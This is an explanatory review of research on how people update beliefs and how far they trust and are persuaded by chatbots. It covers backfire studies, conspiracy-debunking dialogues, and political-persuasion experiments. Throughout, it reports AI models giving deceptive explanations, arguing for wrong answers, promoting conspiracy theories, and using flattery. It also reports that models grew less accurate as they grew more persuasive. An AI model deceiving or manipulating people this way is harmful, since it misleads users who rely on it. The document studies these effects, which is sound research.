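If people do change their beliefs more after good news than after bad, the difference is probably small. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017), 27 people changed their estimates by about one percentage point more after good news (d = 0.48), whereas a Bayesian model predicted larger changes after bad news. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) reports a smaller effect among 604 people (d = 0.16), about a third of whom gave more weight to bad news. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) found no asymmetry in a financial task. People may generally change their beliefs too little after either kind of news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread "conservatism", meaning smaller changes than Bayes' rule requires.

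### Does contrary evidence backfire?

People who underweight contrary evidence still move towards it, but too slowly. The backfire effect is the much stronger claim that contrary evidence can strengthen their original belief. If this were common, correcting people would often do harm.

The idea became famous through *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Students read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. For some of them, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had had such weapons than conservatives who did not read it. In a second experiment, the weapons correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, but a correction about tax cuts did.

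These results came from small groups of conservatives within modest student samples. The question about weapons was also complicated. Participants were asked whether Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived, so a reader could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports that no correction backfired in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, many chosen because they divide the parties. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock likewise found no backlash in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

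Most researchers now think backfire is rare at best. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, note that some apparent cases may come from unreliable measurement. Answers to a single survey question are noisy, and in a small group chance alone will sometimes shift them away from the evidence. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the effect does not explain why political misperceptions last. He gives more weight to how quickly corrections wear off and how often politicians and the media repeat the claim. The liberals in Kaplan's study fit this view too, since even their political beliefs weakened slightly on average.

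People can accept a correction without changing the opinions that seem to depend on it. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) gave Americans fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. They may have supported him for other reasons, so their unchanged opinion of him does not necessarily show resistance to evidence.

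### When it is reasonable to doubt the evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better designed, and said it had become more convinced of that view. A rational reader would have reacted in some of the same ways, although psychologists often cite the experiment as proof of bias.

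When evidence is surprising, a reader has to decide whether the belief or the source is wrong. In the earlier example of joint updating, credence in an unlikely claim rose from 0.10 to 0.50 because the source was 80 per cent likely to be reliable. If the same claim comes from a website that is 30 per cent likely to be reliable, credence should rise only to 0.17.

A sceptic should also trust the website less afterwards, and a believer should trust it more, so they can disagree about its quality even if neither has a motive to favour one side. But both should become more confident in the claim. A reader should become less confident only if they think the website is wrong more often than right. The model can therefore justify the low ratings that Lord's participants gave to unwelcome studies, but not why both sides became more certain after reading mixed evidence.

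Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand applied this reasoning to politics in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Experimenters often show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence and treat any difference in their reactions as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the two groups start with different beliefs about the facts and about which sources are reliable. To show that motives matter, researchers must change what people want to be true without changing their existing beliefs.

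In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same researchers measured people's beliefs about disputed political questions before and after giving them informative but imperfect evidence. People who scored higher on tests of analytic thinking ended up closer to the answer that Bayes' rule gave. This counts against the popular idea that clever people mainly use their reasoning to defend their own side.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler tested for motivated reasoning while holding prior beliefs constant. He asked people to guess a politically sensitive figure, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the real figure was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message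 gave them no information about the source. They were still more inclined to trust messages that favoured their own party. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the design removes the effect of prior beliefs, which may explain much of people's resistance outside the laboratory.

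## Do people trust a machine as they trust a person?

People's existing opinion of a source affects how much its evidence changes their minds. Many people have an opinion of machines in general before a particular one tells them anything. They may expect it to be impartial and exact, or to make mistakes no human would. Because chatbots hold conversations, people can also judge them by the cues they use to judge each other, such as a confident tone. Those cues may be less closely tied to accuracy in a machine than in a person.

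### Measuring reliance on advice

To measure how far people follow advice, researchers usually ask for an estimate, show some advice, and ask for the estimate again. They then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a river is 400 km long, hears an adviser say 600 km, and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 km of the 200 km towards the adviser's figure, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The average weight in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues was 0.39.

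A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the person and the adviser make independent errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weight is:

variance of own errors ÷ (variance of own errors + variance of adviser's errors)

If a person's errors are typically 100 km and the adviser's are typically 50 km, this gives 10,000 ÷ 12,500, or 0.8, so moving halfway would be too little. The weight-on-advice formula doesn't work for questions with only two answers, so most of the experiments below count how often people adopt the adviser's answer.

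### Aversion, appreciation and chatbots

Before chatbots were common, researchers reported two findings that seem to conflict. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its advice, even when it outperformed humans. This became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a human. Both findings can be true if people expect a lot from machines at first and lose trust quickly after an error.

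The subject of the advice also matters. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 (an AI's) to 100 (a human's). The average was 63. They leaned towards the AI only on technology, and preferred a human most strongly on dating.

The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* offers an explanation for such differences. It covered 82,078 participants in 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured humans. The review includes robots as well as software, and attitudes as well as behaviour, so it is only a rough guide to how people respond to a chatbot. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people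 who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect".

An experiment with an actual chatbot gave a different result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American adults answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of their answers by text with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. After each conversation, participants answered again and learned the correct answer.

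Participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's answer 65 per cent of the time. The gap was already present in the first conversation, where 83 per cent of those who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, against 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a person. Earlier correct answers also increased GPT-5's influence more than a person's. GPT-5 persuaded people in 90 per cent of final conversations after four correct answers, and in 55 per cent when only two of the four had been correct. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

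GPT-5 probably gave better arguments, though. Its messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor or a teacher.

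### What a chatbot's explanations reveal

A person who can explain something fluently and at length usually knows something about it. A chatbot can write fluently whether or not its answer is right, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a chatbot's answers from its explanations. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see it. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

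One way to score these estimates is to pick a correct answer and an incorrect one at random and check which received the higher estimate. Guessing would put the correct answer ahead half the time. The models' own probabilities put it ahead in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, but participants' estimates did so in only 59 or 60 per cent. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the models' explanations did not convey.

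Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Some of that may be because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right, and someone used to better performance would expect more. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

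In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure".

Explanations can do more harm when they support a false answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 people and text from GPT-3, another old model. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason.

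| Effect on belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison may exaggerate how persuasive deception is, because people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their ratings when an honest system confirms it. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so the results are a better guide to deliberate deception than to a chatbot's everyday errors.

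Participants did believe false headlines less when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking gave no clear protection, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to accept a deceptive explanation of it.

Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, the chatbots used mathematics more often when arguing for correct answers, but its use did not predict whether they persuaded people. Flattery did predict persuasion, but the researchers didn't vary it experimentally, so it may not have been the cause.

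Human advisers were less convincing when they had to defend a falsehood. They succeeded in 65 per cent of final conversations when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing against it. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. The human advisers did worst with false claims that contradicted their own earlier answers, perhaps because people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe. If chatbots don't share this difficulty, listeners lose a useful cue. However, the difference between humans and GPT-5 was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that listeners lose this cue.

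People may also take apparent neutrality and a humanlike manner as cues to trust a chatbot. A chatbot has no obvious career or party to protect, which could make it seem honest, just as Walster's criminal seemed more honest when he argued against his own interest. Participants in Jones's experiment also found GPT-5 more likeable than the human advisers. Neither cue is good evidence of accuracy, because a company can give a chatbot a neutral or friendly style without making its answers more accurate. These experiments didn't vary either cue separately, so they can't show how much each one contributes to trust.

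### Does an AI label change the effect?

Labelling advice as the work of a machine doesn't change its content, so any effect of the label comes from what people think of machines. In research on algorithm appreciation, people follow advice more when it carries this label. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* describes a 2019 sales study with the opposite result. A chatbot sold as well as professional human agents, but customers bought less when it disclosed that it was a machine. Customers may dislike being sold to by a machine even if they believe what it says about the product.

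The experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about conversation. They never told participants whether the adviser was human. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but 53 per cent of those who talked to a person also thought they had been talking to an AI. Among those who talked to a person, this guess made no clear difference to whether the adviser persuaded them (51 per cent against 47 per cent). With only 123 people in this comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points. Participants may also have based their guesses on how well the adviser argued. A better test would give everyone the same message and randomly vary whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

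A label therefore doesn't reliably make people more careful. Its effect seems to depend on the task, and it sometimes increases reliance.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person hands over one task but still controls the reasoning.

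Their experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

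People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong. Access raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

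The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because most of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall. If they affected only the people who consulted it, accuracy among those people fell by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

People who followed a wrong answer may also have checked it and missed the error. But they accepted correct answers only 1.16 times as often as wrong ones, so any checking they did was ineffective, and learning that someone had accepted an answer should barely change our confidence that it was right.

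The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question.

| | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |

People under time pressure seemed to follow wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, but the effect of time pressure on the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

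In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but self-rated experts in the subject were not.

### When nobody reveals the errors

People might learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested this in three experiments with American students and GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the correct answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The table shows how often it changed the student's answer.

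| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed after each conversation? | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much less on a bad chatbot when they learned the correct answers. If they didn't learn them, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. Their trust generally started high and fell only when they had evidence of errors, which fits the early findings on algorithm aversion.

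People sometimes followed a source they recognised as unreliable. Students who had seen the correct answers rated the bad chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still accepted its answer to a question they were unsure about. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

The tests without feedback were unusually difficult. The researchers chose two questions that each student had confidently answered correctly and two that the student had confidently answered incorrectly. A chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong would each agree with the student twice and disagree twice, so the student could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. Outside the laboratory, people's confident beliefs are more often right, and a source that keeps contradicting them would look suspicious. Earlier studies with human advisers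 found that people could partly judge the quality of advice without feedback.

These experiments come close to the test for capture proposed at the start, because the researchers let the source be wrong and observed whether anything exposed the error. But they also prohibited students from looking anything up, so students without feedback had no independent check. Five short conversations also can't show whether regular users would choose to stop checking.

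### What helps people check

Feedback is the best-supported remedy, but it is incomplete. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right, wrong AI answers still reduced accuracy. People also often ask chatbots about things they can never verify.

A chatbot could instead express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues selected cases from their second set of experiments in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But they did not answer more questions correctly themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one, so the benefit depends on whether they can look elsewhere.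 The method also requires a model whose probabilities are reasonably accurate.

Specific warnings may help in a similar way. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases. General warnings seem less useful, as they were with repeated statements. Jones's participants had read a general warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

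Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's might encourage them to think first. This is clearly not enough to stop them being misled, since participants in both Jones's and Danry's experiments answered before they saw the advice. It may have given some protection, but neither experiment included people who saw the advice first for comparison. A first answer seems to help more when people have good reason to be sure. In Jones's data, a chatbot arguing for the truth was more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood by only about one percentage point when people were 50 per cent confident, but by about 17 points when they were 90 per cent confident.

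### Brain studies of AI use

In the best-known brain study of chatbot use, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different brain regions was less coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt" and reported that it persisted when people wrote without the tool in the last session. But only 18 people took part in that session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

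*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results, and questions whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis. Even if the results hold up, weaker connectivity during the task may only mean that people were doing less of the writing, and they would be expected to remember less of a text they had not fully composed. A lasting effect would be more worrying, but the evidence for one comes from the smallest group.

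A study of doctors that Shaw and Nave cite gives more direct evidence of lost skill. Doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI recommendations during endoscopy became worse at diagnosing without them. A doctor who loses that skill has one less way to notice when the AI is wrong.

Kosmyna's study did not measure whether people believed anything ChatGPT told them, and the fMRI studies of expert advice described earlier used human experts. These studies can't show whether the brain handles a chatbot's claims differently from a person's. Researchers could test this by scanning people as they read the same claims, some true and some false, attributed to either a chatbot or a human expert, and measuring how strongly they believe each claim before and after reading it.

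## How far can conversation with a machine change beliefs, and for how long?

Few people care whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth, so it isn't very surprising that a chatbot can change their answer. Conspiracy theories are a harder test. According to some influential accounts, people believe these theories because they meet psychological needs, so evidence should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the evidence was too weak and did not address each person's own reasons.

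### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers then instructed GPT-4 Turbo to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

This let the chatbot answer each person's own argument. In an article for general readers, Costello and colleagues give the example of people who doubt that hijacked planes brought down the Twin Towers, on the grounds that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees that the fuel can't melt steel, but points out that the fire can more than halve the steel's strength, which is enough to make a tower collapse.

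Belief fell by about 20 per cent, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 64. About a quarter of participants no longer believed the conspiracy theory. Even people who had been certain began to doubt it. The fall in belief was about as large two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

In 2026, the journal Science warned readers about problems with the paper's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and again report a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that was still present after two months. Some independent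 support comes from political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who says he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the method does not depend on people knowing that they are talking to an AI. This counts against the idea that people defer to a machine because they think it is impartial. In *Just the facts*, researchers varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted after most of the changes. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy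 Theories Crumble*. Their explanations are weaker evidence than the experiments, because people don't always know what changed their minds.

A chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals to older conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested newer ones, about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 believers either talked to the chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet, or discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot could still reduce belief when investigators knew little. It questioned people's reasoning as well as their facts, and said when there wasn't enough information to conclude anything.

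*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to beliefs closely tied to prejudice. Together, these experiments suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to the argument that convinced them. Some of the resistance to evidence described earlier may therefore have occurred because the evidence didn't address people's reasons for believing. Kaplan's participants, for example, all read the same five challenges to each belief, regardless of why they held it.

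### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Political opinions differ from factual beliefs because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

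On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The points measure how far opinions moved, not how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 39, for example, still disagrees. The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added.

| Change | Extra effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
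| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. An organisation therefore doesn't need the largest model to run a persuasive chatbot.

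Any chatbot can respond to what someone writes during a conversation. The experiment on personal information measured only the further benefit of knowing things such as the person's initial opinion, age and party. The small benefit it found doesn't show that relevance is unimportant, so it needn't conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the chatbot addressed each person's reasons.

Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's experiments were much larger, so they were better able to detect a difference of about 3 points.

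Opinions about election candidates can be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, chatbots moved opponents of their candidate by 1.5 to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the candidate, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The shifts were about 10 points among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The American shifts may have been smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

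David Rand told Scientific American that even the American effect was larger than researchers would expect from campaign advertisements. But people can ignore an advertisement, whereas these participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot and knew it would try to persuade them.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Comparing a chatbot with an advertisement doesn't show whether a skilled person could be as persuasive as the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on British policy questions, in which people were randomly matched with either an AI or a human without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. The systems tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

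| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

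Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Some people near the middle of the scale might have crossed the midpoint anyway, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants gave up real money, but the sums were small, and people may give more freely from a bonus than from their own savings.

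These experiments all took place in writing, which put the humans at a disadvantage. Human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. People speak several times faster than the debaters typed. Canvassers also normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and expression. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI would win a spoken debate.

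### Why the number of claims matters

To test how much speed and length contributed, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers think the AI usually wins by making more factual claims. The restrictions cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

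The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a total of only four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Humans may choose their claims better or present them more effectively. A relationship between group averages also can't show how much the number of claims affects any one person.

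More claims might persuade people because each one adds a little evidence, or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign of credibility. That would be a mistake, because a chatbot told to defend a policy can produce 37 supporting claims whether the policy is good or bad. The length of the list is therefore almost no evidence about the policy's merits (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The individual claims may still be good evidence, but a careful listener would allow for the ones the chatbot left out.

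### Are the most persuasive chatbots less accurate?

A professional fact-checker reviewed the chatbot's claims from the original conspiracy conversations and rated 99.2 per cent of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. So a chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate, at least when the facts support its argument.

On political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In two experiments with GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent and from 82 to 72 per cent. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods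 would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

These chatbots may have become less accurate because they were making more claims, without the errors themselves making them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. However, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps. There is better evidence that errors don't make a persuader less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with opinion change. People were also hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

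In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use the same method to spread false beliefs. They had AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories, and concluded that people are not naturally better at resisting a misleading chatbot than an accurate one.

Accurate information still had some advantages. Debunking produced more large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of a misleading conversation. People who talked to a debunking chatbot also wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media, while misleading conversations had little effect on people's posts. Telling the chatbot to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

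According to Nature Asia (2025), the chatbots in Lin's election experiments made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of these claims in all three countries. Telling a chatbot to be truthful may also help less with political opinions than with conspiracy theories, because it is hard to make a good case for a faked Moon landing using only true statements, but a chatbot can argue for most policies by selecting favorable facts.

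Chatbots can also change what people remember. NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article and later answered questions about it. In between, four groups either discussed the article with a chatbot or read an AI summary of it, each of which was either honest or contained false details. A fifth group did neither. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show precisely how much more harmful the conversation was than the summary.

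### How long do the changes last?

The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months without obvious weakening, but effects on political opinions have faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For a revised version of the 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again that September. The table shows the results for those who answered.

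| Measure | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinion, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Political opinion, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months (not detectable) |
| Charity donation, AI and canvassers | 21.3 and 6.6 pence | Neither detectable after about 4.5 months |

About 14 per cent of the AI's effect on political opinion therefore remained at the follow-up. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and about a third of participants in the opinion experiments did not respond to it. Adjusting for the missing responses did not remove the AI's small lead over humans.

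Changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories may last longer than changes in political opinions because the chatbot has answered a specific argument. Someone who learns that heat weakens steel before melting it has a reason to reject the argument about jet fuel whenever it comes up again. An opinion on taxation depends on many considerations, and people keep hearing about them from other sources. But the studies also used different models, participants and follow-up periods, so we can't tell from comparing them why one effect lasted longer.

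Even a short-lived change can matter if the person acts on it before it fades. The charity kept the first round of donations, even though the conversations no longer affected giving months later. A voter who changes their mind the day before an election only needs to hold the new opinion until they vote. But if one conversation loses most of its effect within months, a source would probably need repeated contact to control someone's beliefs. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated persuasion by a chatbot add up.

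### Would it work outside an experiment?

All these experiments used volunteers, and most recruited paid survey participants, who have more reason than most people to keep reading. In the 2026 opinion experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend that long discussing a policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive each message is.

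Most of the results also depend on people reporting their own beliefs, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A wish to please is unlikely to explain all the results, because it would not easily produce an effect that lasts for months, and the donation experiment measured what people did with money. Still, moving a slider from 40 to 53 is much easier than changing a vote or leaving a group of fellow believers.

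People may be more guarded when they suspect a motive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. This is consistent with research on human sources. It also means that distrust can lead people to keep a misconception despite an accurate correction.

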